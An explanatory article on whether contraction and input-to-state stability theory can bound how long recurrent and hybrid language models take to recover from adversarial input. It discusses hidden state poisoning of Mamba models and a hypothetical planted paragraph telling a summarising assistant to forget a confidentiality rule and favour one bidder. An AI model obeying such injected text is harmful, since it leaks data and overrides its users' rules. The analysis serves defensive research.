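# Can stability theory guarantee that recurrent language models recover from adversarial input?

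## What does it mean for a recurrent language model to recover?

A language model is a program that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. A recurrent language model reads the tokens one at a time and stores information about them in its state, a vector or matrix of fixed size. When it reaches token 50,000, whatever it retains of the previous 49,999 is in that state.

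Much of the text that such models read comes from strangers, in web pages, e-mails and shared files. Anyone who can place a passage in that text can change the model's state, and the change may keep affecting the output long after the passage ends. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, point out that people have already hidden instructions to language models in scientific papers, which automated literature-review tools may then read.

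Control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep machines on course, has long dealt with a similar problem. Engineers want to know whether a system returns to the path it would otherwise have followed after a disturbance ends, and how soon. Stability theory is the set of results that answer these questions. Whether they help with language models depends on how a model updates its state and on which of at least three meanings of "recover" one has in mind.

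### The state and its update

Let x_t be the token at position t, once the model has turned it into a vector, and let h_t be the state after reading it. Every recurrent layer then has the form

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

with the same function f at every position. The layer computes its output, y_t, from the new state. The old tokens themselves are gone.

Attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer models that have dominated the field, stores a pair of vectors for every past token and compares each new token with all of them, so its memory grows with the text. An attacker's sentence therefore stays available for as long as it remains in the context, but so does every sentence that the attacker would like the model to lose. In a purely recurrent model, the influence of both can fade.

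The simplest recurrent layer is the tanh network:

h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

Training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b. The function tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. It is steep near zero and almost flat far from zero, so the effect of a small change in the old state depends on what that state is.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds gates and carries two vectors, a cell state for storage and a hidden state that the rest of the network uses. At each token, it computes three gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state entry by entry to set how much of it remains. The input gate scales the new content before the layer adds it to the cell state. The output gate sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state, so when this gate is nearly closed,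 the cell state can hold information that has no visible effect for the moment.

Mamba, which appeared in 2023, belongs to a newer family, the selective state-space models (selective SSMs). In the notation of Le Mercier and colleagues, its update is

h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + B̄_t x_t,  y_t = C_t h_t

Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A),  Δ_t = softplus(a linear function of x_t)

The matrix A is diagonal, so each entry of the state has its own multiplier. Softplus is a smooth function with only positive values, so the step size Δ_t is positive for every token. For an entry where A equals −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps about 90 percent of the old value, and a step size of 5 keeps less than 1 percent. The model computes Δ_t from the token it is reading, so whoever chooses the tokens also influences how much of the earlier state is kept.

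For a given input, Mamba multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a vector, which makes it an affine recurrence. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, sort recurrent layers by whether the derivative of the new state with respect to the old one depends on the old state. It doesn't in Mamba, but it does in a tanh network, because tanh is nonlinear, and in an LSTM, because the gates take the hidden state as an input. Much of what stability theory can guarantee depends on this difference.

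### Recurrent layers in the models of 2026

Some research models are recurrent throughout, including Mamba-2.8b, a 2.8-billion-parameter model that Le Mercier and colleagues attack. The very large models with recurrent layers are hybrids that mix those layers with attention.

Recurrence is no longer confined to small or experimental systems. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 69 recurrent layers, 24 attention layers and a context of about a million tokens, according to its model card (*Kimi K3*). In October 2026 the company released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it describes as its most capable model of that size (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the new model uses the same base with further training. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points at launch, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra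 at 53 each (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Qwen, Alibaba's model group, describes its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 as 23 repeats of three recurrent layers and one attention layer. The earlier Qwen 3.5 has the same three-to-one mix in 60 layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) presents a family of Mamba–Transformer hybrids. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest of them, which has 550 billion parameters and uses Mamba-2, a variant with a single multiplier for each block of the state. Mamba blocks make up seven eighths of AI21 Labs' Jamba, a larger recurrent share than in the Qwen models.

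The recurrent layers in the Kimi and Qwen models are close relatives of Mamba. Qwen uses a design named Gated DeltaNet. Moonshot uses Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced. Despite the name, a KDA layer keeps no list of past tokens. Its state is a matrix H that works like a lookup table: multiply it by a "key" vector and it returns a "value" vector. With the letters changed a little, the update that *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out is

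H_t = H_{t−1} D_t + β_t (v_t − H_{t−1} D_t k_t) k_tᵀ

The layer first fades the old table by multiplying it by a diagonal matrix D_t, which has a separate factor for each feature of the keys. It then looks up the current key k_t in the faded table, compares the result with the target value v_t, and writes a fraction β_t of the error into the table. Gated DeltaNet does the same with one fading factor for the whole table. In both designs, the factors come from the current input and the update is affine in H, so an analysis of affine recurrences applies to the recurrent layers of all these large hybrids.

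Developers use recurrent layers to reduce the memory and computation needed for long texts. Each recurrent layer in Qwen3.8 stores 128 tables of 128 by 128 numbers, or about 2.1 million numbers, regardless of the text's length. Each Mamba-2 layer in Nemotron 3 Ultra stores the same amount. An attention layer in Qwen3.8 stores 2,048 numbers per token, so it holds more than a recurrent layer after 1,024 tokens and 256 times as much at the model's native limit of 262,144 tokens. NVIDIA attributes much of Nemotron 3 Ultra's speed to storing less data for attention and doing less computation for it.

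### One model, two runs

The natural way to judge whether a model has recovered is to compare it with the same model run on the same text without the attack. Both runs begin with identical benign text. The attacked run then receives the attack span, a stretch of tokens that the attacker chooses, while the clean run receives harmless text of the same length. After the span, both runs receive the same benign text again.

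The attacker controls only the tokens inside the span, not the model's weights or the text before or after it. Le Mercier and colleagues study one attacker who writes plain sentences with no access to the model's internals and another who can inspect every weight. This difference in knowledge matters a lot in an experiment but hardly at all in a proof, because a bound that holds for every possible span of a given length also covers the best-informed attacker.

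In a purely recurrent model, the two runs enter the span with the same state and read the same tokens after it. Any later difference between them must therefore pass through the state. For a single affine layer the bookkeeping is short. Write the update as h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t), and mark the attacked run with a hat. After the span the inputs agree, so subtracting one run from the other cancels b:

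h_t − ĥ_t = A(x_t) (h_{t−1} − ĥ_{t−1})

The attack's remaining effect on the recurrent state is the difference at the end of the span. After that, only the benign tokens determine, through A(x_t), how this difference changes. In a hybrid model, the attack can also affect later outputs through the attention layers, which still hold the attack span.

This comparison applies while a model is reading. Once the model starts to write, each token it produces becomes its next input, so a small difference between the runs can make their inputs differ again.

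### Recovery time

Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, turned this comparison into a number. Their subject is LSTMs inside industrial control systems, where a faulty sensor rather than an attacker supplies the bad input, but the definition carries over unchanged. Let t₀ be the first position from which the two inputs agree for good, let y_t and ŷ_t be the outputs of the clean and attacked runs, and choose a tolerance e. The recovery time is

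T(e) = min{ t ≥ t₀ : ‖y_s − ŷ_s‖ ≤ e for every s ≥ t } − t₀

The recovery time is the number of tokens after the attack span until the two outputs come within e of each other and stay there. If that never happens, the recovery time is infinite. Yoshihara and colleagues call a system resilient when its recovery time is finite.

The recovery time depends on the tolerance. Suppose the state is a single number, the output equals the state, each token multiplies the difference between the runs by 0.9, and the difference starts at 1. The recovery time is 44 tokens with a tolerance of 0.01 and 66 with a tolerance of 0.001. With a tolerance of zero it is infinite, because the difference keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A language model's output is a list of scores, one per token in the vocabulary, and a sensible tolerance depends on how close the leading scores are. If the best token leads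 the runner-up by more than 2e, changing each score by at most e cannot change which token comes first. If the two are nearly tied, even a tiny difference left over from the attack can change it.

The words "for every s ≥ t" also matter, because they keep a temporary match between the runs' outputs from counting as recovery. In Mamba, the matrix C_t, which reads the output off the state, changes with the current token. The runs can differ in a part of the state that C_t does not read for a thousand tokens, and their outputs can then diverge when a later token makes the layer read that part. Comparing states instead of outputs avoids this problem. Chung and colleagues do so in their experiments: they add random noise to the state at step 20, feed the noisy and clean runs the same inputs, and track the size of the difference relative to its initial size. This test is stricter, because if the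 states match in every layer of a purely recurrent model, the outputs match too, while matching outputs prove little about the states.

T(e) depends on the particular texts, including the benign text that follows the attack, so measuring it on one document is little help in predicting it for the next. Yoshihara and colleagues avoid this problem for LSTMs by using the weights to compute an upper bound that holds for every input in a given range. Even a finite bound may be too long to be useful, because real documents end. If 3,000 tokens remain and the model needs 5,000 to recover, it will answer the user's question while the attack still affects it.

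### Three things people mean by recovery

Suppose a company gives a purely recurrent assistant a 300-page file of bids and asks for a summary. Page 3 has a rule that the summary must not include any bidder's prices. On page 120, a bidder named Halden has planted a paragraph that tells the assistant to forget the earlier pages and favour Halden. The remaining 180 pages are ordinary. The clean run uses the same file, but with an ordinary paragraph about delivery dates in place of the planted one.

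Recovery can mean that the attacker's influence fades. By page 300 the two runs give nearly the same scores to every next token, and the preference for Halden has left no detectable trace. Recovery time measures this kind of recovery, and the stability theorems address it by bounding the distance between two runs under the same input.

The summary might still print the prices. If the planted paragraph erased the rule on page 3, the assistant can't rebuild it from the state, however much more it reads. Two files with opposite rules on page 3 would now produce the same state, so nothing computed from that state could tell them apart. Getting lost information back is a different kind of recovery and needs a source outside the state, such as a repeat of the rule on page 290 or, in a hybrid model, attention layers that still hold page 3. Le Mercier and colleagues expect attention to help in this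 way, but only partly.

The two runs can agree at page 300 even if one of them has lost the rule, because the clean run may have lost it too, through ordinary forgetting over 297 pages. They can also seem to agree because nothing in the text has yet touched on the rule. A guarantee that any two states draw together under the same input also applies to differences that a user wanted to keep, so the distance to the clean run can fall to zero because both runs have lost the rule.

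Most users probably take recovery to mean that the assistant behaves acceptably again. This definition judges the assistant by a standard of conduct instead of by the clean run, which may itself fall short of that standard, for example by printing the prices. The assistant can also behave well while the adversarial input still influences it. It may have learned in training to ignore orders that it finds inside documents, so that it writes a neutral summary while its state still differs from the clean run's. A later question about which bidder to choose could then lead it to name Halden again.

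Timing can also make the two differ. An assistant that acts as it reads could e-mail the prices to a bidder 50 tokens after page 120 and still match the clean run in every respect 2,000 tokens later. Le Mercier and colleagues list forgotten access restrictions and lost redaction tags among the dangers for such agents, and in those cases the harm can be done before the recovery time ends.

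## What do contraction and input-to-state stability prove about recovery?

To show that an attacker's influence fades, a theorem has to bound the distance between the clean and attacked runs once both read the same text again. Contraction gives such a bound, which also limits how many tokens recovery can take. The better-known property, input-to-state stability (ISS), does not guarantee that two runs converge because it only limits the size of one run's state, but its incremental version (δISS) does guarantee convergence.

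### Contraction

An update f is contracting if there is a single number λ below 1 such that

‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ ‖h − h′‖

for every pair of states h and h′ and every input x. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and the same x appears in both terms on the left. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, take this as their definition of a stable recurrent model.

We can check for contraction in the tanh network by comparing two copies that receive the same token. The terms U x + b cancel when we subtract one copy's input to tanh from the other's, and tanh never increases the distance between two numbers. The new states are therefore at most ‖W‖ times as far apart as the old ones, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W stretches any vector. If ‖W‖ is 0.9, the network contracts at rate 0.9 whatever the input.

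The idea is older than the name "contraction analysis." Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, trace it to work on forced oscillators by the German mathematicians Trefftz and Reissig, and Aminzare and Sontag (2014) add that Demidovich and Yoshizawa found the basic ideas independently. Davydov and Bullo (2024) credit the name to Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine, whose work brought the subject to the attention of control engineers. Lohmiller and Slotine's method uses the derivative of the update. Any two states can be joined by a line of intermediate states. If the update shrinks every tiny segment of that line by the factor λ, it shrinks the whole line by at least as much, so the two ends move closer together.

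Classical stability theory, which goes back to Lyapunov, usually concerns whether a system returns to one resting point. Contraction means that any two trajectories converge towards each other. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) illustrates the difference with a worked example. Comparing trajectories is more natural for a language model, because every token moves the state, leaving no resting point to return to.

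### From a contraction rate to a recovery time

Suppose the two states differ by at most D when the attack span ends. After one shared token they differ by at most λD, after two by λ²D, and after n by λⁿD. The readout, the function that turns the state into outputs, can stretch this difference by at most its Lipschitz constant L. The outputs therefore agree within a tolerance ε once L D λⁿ ≤ ε, which means

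n ≥ log(LD/ε) / log(1/λ)

The outputs also stay within ε from then on, because the bound keeps falling. The right-hand side, rounded up, is an upper limit on the recovery time. If the readout changes from token to token, as Mamba's C_t does, L has to hold for every value it takes.

| Contraction rate λ | Tokens if LD/ε = 1,000 | Tokens if LD/ε = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 132 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 1,375 |
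| 0.999 | 6,905 | 13,809 |

Making the state difference D a thousand times larger only doubles the limit in this example, because the limit depends on D only through a logarithm. The rate λ has a much larger effect. When λ is close to 1, the limit is roughly ln(LD/ε)/(1 − λ), so raising λ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the limit about ten times as long.

The rate λ holds for every token, and D can be set to the largest difference that any attack could produce. One calculation therefore covers every attack, even one by the best-informed attacker, and any benign text that follows it.

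A value for D can come from the range of the state. Each entry of a tanh state lies between −1 and 1, so two states with 1,024 entries are never more than 64 apart. It can also come from the inputs. Suppose that changing a token's vector by a distance δ changes the new state by at most L_x δ. Each attack token then adds at most L_x δ to the difference, while contraction shrinks what the earlier ones left behind. After m attack tokens the total is at most

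L_x δ (1 − λᵐ) / (1 − λ)

which never exceeds L_x δ / (1 − λ). At λ = 0.9, the bound on D for an endless attack is ten times the bound for a single token, and this adds about 22 tokens to the recovery limit. At 0.99 it is a hundred times as large and adds about 458. Repeating a malicious paragraph over and over brings the attacker less and less.

Miller and Hardt use much the same sum to compare a full model with a copy that starts from a zero state only k tokens ago. The outputs agree within ε if

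k ≥ log(L L_x B / ((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ)

where B is the largest size of an input. The last k tokens are then enough to reproduce the model's predictions to that accuracy, and Miller and Hardt conclude that stable models "cannot have long-term memory".

The same λ applies to information the user wants kept, such as the rule on page 3 of the file of bids. If a model must keep at least a tenth of some difference in its state for m tokens, λᵐ must be at least 0.1. With LD/ε = 1,000, the recovery limit is at least 3m tokens. If a rule has to survive in this way for 50,000 tokens, the limit on recovery from an attack is therefore at least 150,000 tokens.

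The limit is an upper bound and can be much longer than the actual recovery time. A λ of 0.999 may reflect one rare token and one direction in the state, while ordinary text shrinks differences much faster.

### Contraction in a changed metric

Some updates make the difference between two states grow before it shrinks. Suppose a state has two entries and each token turns the difference (d₁, d₂) into (0.5d₁ + 4d₂, 0.5d₂). Starting from (0, 1), the larger entry goes from 1 to 4, stays at 4, and then falls to 3, 2, 1.25 and 0.75. The difference eventually shrinks toward zero, but the update fails the definition of contraction on the first token if we measure distance by the larger entry.

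A different metric, or way of measuring distance, fixes this. We can weight the second entry by 16, so that the distance M is the larger of |d₁| and 16|d₂|. The new |d₁| is at most 0.5M + 4(M/16) = 0.75M, and the new 16|d₂| is at most 0.5M, so every token shrinks M by at least a quarter.

The result has to go back into ordinary units before it can bound a recovery time. M is never smaller than the ordinary distance and never more than 16 times as large, so after n tokens the ordinary distance is at most 16 × 0.75ⁿ times what it was at the start. In general there is an overshoot constant K in front of the shrinking factor:

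‖h_n − ĥ_n‖ ≤ K λⁿ ‖h_0 − ĥ_0‖

The recovery limit becomes log(K L D/ε) / log(1/λ). In the example, the factor of 16 costs about ten more tokens.

Many papers include K in the definition. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) does so for a family of networks from control engineering. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), a paper on robot control, also requires the same K and λ to hold for all input sequences and starting states. The rates in different papers aren't always comparable. *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory* (Zakwan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies a factor of 1 − ρ to the squared distance, so a ρ of 0.19 corresponds to a λ of 0.9.

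The metric may also vary with time and state. Tran and colleagues require upper and lower limits on how much it can stretch or shrink distances. Without the lower limit, the measured distance between two runs could shrink while the runs diverge. If their real difference doubles at every token while the unit of measurement grows fourfold, the measured distance halves each time. Tran and colleagues prove that, with both limits and a differentiable update, contraction is equivalent to a bound of the form above for every pair of trajectories. An analyst who can't show contraction in the ordinary distance may therefore have picked the wrong metric, and finding a good one is often the hard part of the proof.

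### Properties that limit size

Bounded-input bounded-output stability is much weaker. It requires that if the inputs stay below some size, the outputs stay below some size too. A running total h_t = h_{t−1} + x_t fails this requirement because a steady input of 1 makes it grow forever.

Keeping a network's state bounded does not guarantee recovery, as gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, show. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove that once every entry of a GRU's state lies between −1 and 1, it stays there, whatever the weights and inputs. But *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) points out that two copies of a standard GRU that start from different states may never converge to each other under the same input, and it replaces the GRU's update with a contracting one.

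*Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization* (Sontag, 1989) introduced the stronger property now known as ISS. Its definition uses two kinds of comparison function. A K function takes a size and returns a size. It is zero at zero and increases continuously, so when it bounds the effect of a disturbance, the bound is zero for no disturbance and grows with the disturbance. A K function that grows without limit is called a K∞ function. A KL function takes a size and a time. At any fixed time it is a K function of the size, and for any fixed size it decreases to zero as time increases. For example, λᵗs is a KL function of size s and time t when 0 < λ < 1.

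In discrete time, which suits a model that reads token by token, a system is ISS if there are a KL function β and a K∞ function γ such that

‖h_t‖ ≤ β(‖h_0‖, t) + γ(largest ‖x‖ so far)

for all starting states and all bounded input sequences. The first term carries the fading effect of the starting state and the second the lasting effect of the inputs. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) notes that the theory for discrete time closely parallels the original one for continuous time.

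It isn't enough to check that a system settles down when the input is zero. In the lecture *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, Sontag gives the example

dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)u

With u = 0 the state x decays exponentially, because the x² term acts only while there is an input. With a constant input of u = 1 the state diverges, and even some inputs that fade to zero make it diverge. A language model that forgets earlier text when given blank input could likewise behave very differently on real text.

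ISS prevents an attacker from permanently enlarging the state. Applied from the end of the attack, the formula implies that the size of the state returns to a range set by the ordinary text that follows. But the clean and attacked states can be at opposite ends of that range, and the range doesn't shrink to a point because text never becomes a stream of zeros.

A one-number model makes the gap concrete:

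h_t = tanh(2 x_t h_{t−1})

This model is ISS with β(s, t) = s/2ᵗ and γ(u) = 4u. If the inputs never exceed ¼ in size, the state at least halves with every token. If they do exceed it, γ is greater than 1 and the state is still smaller than 1, so the bound holds. On a constant input of 1, the state settles near +0.96 or −0.96, depending on its initial sign. Suppose the clean run is at +0.96 and the attack span is a single token with the value −1. This token flips the state to about −0.96, and the 1s that follow keep it there. The two runs stay about 1.9 apart forever, so the recovery time is infinite for any tolerance smaller than that.

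### Incremental input-to-state stability

Angeli (2002), in *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties*, carried the ISS approach over to the stability of trajectories with respect to one another. The definition of δISS has the same two terms as before, with distances in place of sizes:

‖h_t − ĥ_t‖ ≤ β(‖h_0 − ĥ_0‖, t) + γ(largest ‖x − x̂‖ so far)

The bound must hold for every pair of starting states and every pair of input sequences in the permitted range. The one-number tanh model violates it, because its two runs stay apart under identical inputs.

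δISS covers an attack in two steps. Start the clock at the first attack token. The states are equal, so the β term is zero, and at the end of the span they differ by at most D = γ(δ), where δ is the largest difference between a clean token's vector and the attacked one. Then restart the clock. The inputs now agree, γ(0) is zero, and after n more tokens the states differ by at most β(D, n). This fades to zero, so the recovery time is finite for any positive tolerance, provided that the readout has a finite Lipschitz constant.

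Recovery time depends on β. If the best provable bound is β(s, n) = s/(1 + n), the bound on a difference shrinks a thousandfold after 999 tokens and a millionfold after 999,999. For a contracting model with λ = 0.99, this takes 688 and 1,375 tokens. A proof that some β exists, without a formula for it, gives no estimate of recovery time. Yoshihara and colleagues found that earlier work on LSTMs guaranteed recovery without such an estimate, and they derived an explicit β from the weights.

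Contraction yields δISS if the update also has a finite Lipschitz constant L_x with respect to its input. Adding up the effects of the tokens as before gives

‖h_t − ĥ_t‖ ≤ λᵗ ‖h_0 − ĥ_0‖ + (L_x / (1 − λ)) × (largest ‖x − x̂‖ so far)

The two terms measure different things, so *BoBDeLaN* defines forgetting and sensitivity to inputs separately. Contraction alone does not limit how far one token can move the state. A model with λ = 0.5 and a very large L_x would recover quickly after an attack but could produce badly wrong output during it.

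δISS implies ISS, as Bonassi and colleagues note. If a zero state stays at zero under zero input, that motionless run can serve as one of the two, and the distance from it is simply the size of the other run's state. The one-number model shows that the implication doesn't run the other way.

### Lyapunov exponents

Researchers who study trained networks often measure Lyapunov exponents instead of proving a bound. The largest exponent is the average exponential rate at which a tiny difference grows or shrinks along a trajectory. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) defines it, with the symbols changed here, as

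Λ = lim (1/T) ln(‖d_T‖ / ‖d_0‖)

where the initial difference d_0 is infinitesimally small and the time T goes to infinity. An exponent of −0.01 means that small differences shrink by about 1 percent per token on average. Vogt, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, compute these exponents during training and use them as an indicator of whether training is stable. In *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), the estimate comes from following tiny perturbations through the network and averaging over several random input sequences.

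A negative exponent is encouraging, but it is much weaker than contraction because it describes average behavior on typical text, and an attacker can choose other text. For example, suppose the token "a" halves the difference between two runs and the token "b" quadruples it. On text where nine tokens in ten are "a" and the rest are "b", the exponent is about −0.49, equivalent to multiplying the difference by 0.62 per token. But ten "b"s in a row multiply it by more than a million.

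The exponent compares a trajectory only with its immediate neighbours, so it also doesn't show whether large differences shrink. In the one-number tanh model under a steady input of 1, a small nudge near +0.96 shrinks to about a sixth of its size with each token, which makes the exponent about −1.8. Small differences therefore fade extremely fast, but the run at −0.96 never joins the one at +0.96.

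An exponent of zero allows permanent memory but doesn't prove it. *Advantages of biologically-inspired adaptive neural activation in RNNs during learning* (2020) gives the example of a linear recurrent network whose matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects the state without changing its length. All its exponents are zero, and any difference that an attack leaves in the state keeps its full length forever. But a difference that shrinks in proportion to 1/T also has an exponent of zero, because it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

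### What the guarantee depends on

The recovery limit requires one rate below 1 that holds for every token. It isn't enough for each token to shrink the difference a little. If the first token multiplies the difference by 1 − 1/4, the next by 1 − 1/9, the next by 1 − 1/16 and so on, it never falls below half its original size. Tran and colleagues call a bound uniform when it depends only on how much time has passed, not on the starting time. Without uniformity, a limit calculated for page 10 may not hold on page 200.

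The state must also stay within bounds, because otherwise there may be no finite D with which to start the calculation. Bounds matter for the rate as well, because the proof may cover only some states. Zakwan and colleagues use the term "contraction region" for the set of states where the condition holds. If an attack can push the state outside this region, the theorem doesn't apply again until both runs are back inside. Proofs for gated networks therefore usually begin by finding an invariant set, which the state can't leave once it is inside. Bonassi and colleagues also prove that a GRU state that starts outside its invariant set enters it after a finite number of steps, so their weaker condition on the weights eventually applies, even though it works only inside the set.

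Finally, both runs must receive identical inputs after the attack. If their inputs keep differing by up to δ, the bound on the difference between the outputs settles at L L_x δ / (1 − λ) instead of falling to zero. At λ = 0.99, that is a hundred times L L_x δ. The first layer meets this condition when the model only processes a fixed document, but may not when the model generates text, because each run's outputs become its later inputs.

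## How long a recovery time can be certified for LSTMs and other classic recurrent networks?

A limit on recovery time requires one contraction rate that holds for every token and a cap on how far apart an attack can push two states. The tanh network meets both conditions when ‖W‖ is below 1, because it then contracts at rate ‖W‖ and its entries stay between −1 and 1. With 1,024 units, ‖W‖ = 0.9 and a readout with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the outputs agree to within 0.01 at most 84 tokens after the attack. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) proves contraction and δISS from the same kind of condition for echo state networks, which keep their random recurrent weights fixed and train only the readout.

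The LSTM is harder because its gates multiply its state. Its update is

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t,  h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, c is the cell state, h is the hidden state, f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates, and g is the new content. Each gate applies a sigmoid, a smooth function with values between 0 and 1, to a weighted sum of the input and the previous hidden state. The new content applies tanh to a similar sum. Call the matrices that multiply the hidden state in these sums R_f, R_i, R_o and R_g. When two runs have different states, the difference in what they keep is

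f c − f̂ ĉ = f (c − ĉ) + (f − f̂) ĉ

The term f (c − ĉ) is the old difference between the cell states, reduced by the forget gate. The term (f − f̂) ĉ is a new difference, which arises because different hidden states produce different forget gate values. It is proportional to the cell state ĉ, so a proof of δISS needs a bound on the cell state's size.

### Ceilings and ISS

A sigmoid never reaches 1, and with fixed weights and bounded inputs it stays below some definite ceiling. To find it, assume that every input entry has its largest possible size and every hidden entry has size 1, add up the absolute weights in each row, and apply the sigmoid to the largest total. Call the ceilings on the three gates f̄, ī and ō, and the ceiling on the new content ḡ. A cell entry that starts below

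c̄ = ī ḡ / (1 − f̄)

stays below it forever. The assumption of bounded inputs costs nothing in a language model, because a finite vocabulary has a largest vector entry.

Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, used such ceilings to derive a condition for ISS. One of its two inequalities is (1 + ō) f̄ < 1. Since a ceiling computed this way is never below ½, f̄ has to be below ⅔, and a cell that loses a third of its contents at every step has less than 2 percent left after ten. Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, found a weaker requirement:

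f̄ + ō ī ‖R_g‖ < 1

Here f̄ measures how much of the old cell state carries over directly. The product ō ī ‖R_g‖ measures how much can return indirectly, through the output gate into the new content and then through the input gate into the cell.

*Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2025) measures the state by its largest absolute entry instead of its Euclidean length. Its stability condition is f̄ + ī ‖R_g‖_∞ < 1, where ‖R_g‖_∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights in a row. The condition leaves out the output gate, so a training penalty based on it involves fewer weights. For a single unit, the two norms coincide and this condition is stricter than the Euclidean one because it lacks the factor ō, which is less than 1. The paper also gives an explicit decay rate for the effect of the starting state on the state's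 size.

All three conditions guarantee only ISS, which doesn't make the attacked run rejoin the clean one.

### The conditions for δISS

For δISS, Terzi and colleagues follow the differences between two runs through the update. When both runs receive the same input,

new cell difference ≤ f̄ × (cell difference) + a × (hidden difference)

new hidden difference ≤ ō f̄ × (cell difference) + (ō a + q) × (hidden difference)

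with

a = ¼‖R_f‖ c̄ + ī ‖R_g‖ + ¼‖R_i‖ ḡ,  q = ¼ tanh(c̄) ‖R_o‖

The number a covers the ways a difference in the hidden state can enter the cell. The difference can change the forget gate, with an effect proportional to the stored content c̄. It can also change the new content directly, or change the input gate and so how much new content gets in. The number q covers the output gate. The factor ¼ is the maximum slope of the sigmoid.

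The four coefficients form a 2-by-2 matrix A. Repeated multiplication by A shrinks every vector toward zero exactly when A's spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. In that case, the LSTM is δISS. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues, 2023) proved that a stack of LSTM layers is δISS if each layer passes this test separately.

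The GRU has a single state vector, and an update gate z mixes the old state with new content. A reset gate f controls how much of the old state goes into that new content. Writing R_r, R_f and R_z for the recurrent matrices of the new content and the two gates, Bonassi and colleagues prove ISS if ‖R_r‖ f̄ < 1, and δISS inside the invariant set if

‖R_r‖ (¼‖R_f‖ + f̄) < 1 − ¼ ‖R_z‖ (1 + r̄) / (1 − z̄)

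with all norms taken as largest row sums and r̄ the ceiling on the new content. The left side measures how strongly a difference returns through the new content, either directly or by shifting the reset gate. The right side starts from 1 and subtracts the effect of shifting the update gate, which chooses between an old value of size at most 1 and a new one of size at most r̄.

The Chaos-Free Network, a simpler gated design, has a simpler stability test. *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) derives one number per layer and proves that a stack of these layers is δISS if all of the numbers are below 1.

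### Why the tests reject so many networks

The GRU condition contains the factor 1/(1 − z̄), which equals 1 + eˢ, where s is the largest possible total input to the update gate. At s = 8, the factor is already close to 3,000. Bonassi and colleagues trained a GRU without any stability constraint, and it missed their condition by more than 3,000, although its predictions were excellent. A miss that large mostly reflects an exponential function of the weights, so we can infer little from it about how the network behaves.

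The LSTM test has the same factor inside c̄, and it also combines extremes that can't occur together. A sigmoid has slope ¼ only where its value is ½. Where a forget gate equals 0.99, its slope is about 0.01, but the test assumes a gate of 0.99 and a slope of ¼ at once. The ceilings also apply to the whole layer, so one unit with a long memory raises f̄ for every other unit.

The test ρ < 1 is particularly hard to pass for an LSTM with long memory, because it requires ō a < (1 − f̄)(1 − q). Suppose f̄ is 0.99, which lets a tenth of a stored value remain after 229 steps. Since ī and ō are at least ½, ‖R_g‖ has to be below 0.04, and ‖R_f‖ times ḡ has to be below 0.0016. The network may then store a value for a few hundred steps, but that value can hardly affect what the network writes or forgets next. An LSTM that violates these limits may still recover quickly.

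### A limit computed from the weights

Yoshihara and colleagues tighten the test by computing a smaller upper bound on the hidden state. The standard calculation assumes that hidden entries can reach 1. But h = o ⊙ tanh(c), so if ō and c̄ are upper bounds on the output gate and the cell, no hidden entry can exceed ō tanh(c̄). Using this smaller bound in the calculation lowers the bounds on all the gates, which lowers the bound on the hidden state again.

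Each pass k produces a smaller invariant set inside the previous one, and pass 0 is the older test. Yoshihara and colleagues prove that ρ never increases from one pass to the next. The starting state must lie inside the smaller set, which isn't a problem in practice because LSTMs usually start from zero.

One example is an LSTM with one unit, no biases and inputs between −1 and 1. Its three gates and its new content each use a weight of 0.1 on the input and 0.5 on the hidden state. On pass 0, the largest total is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the gate ceilings are 0.646, ḡ is 0.537 and c̄ is 0.979. This gives a = 0.512 and q = 0.094, so the rows of A are (0.646, 0.512) and (0.417, 0.425). The spectral radius is 1.010, so the network narrowly fails.

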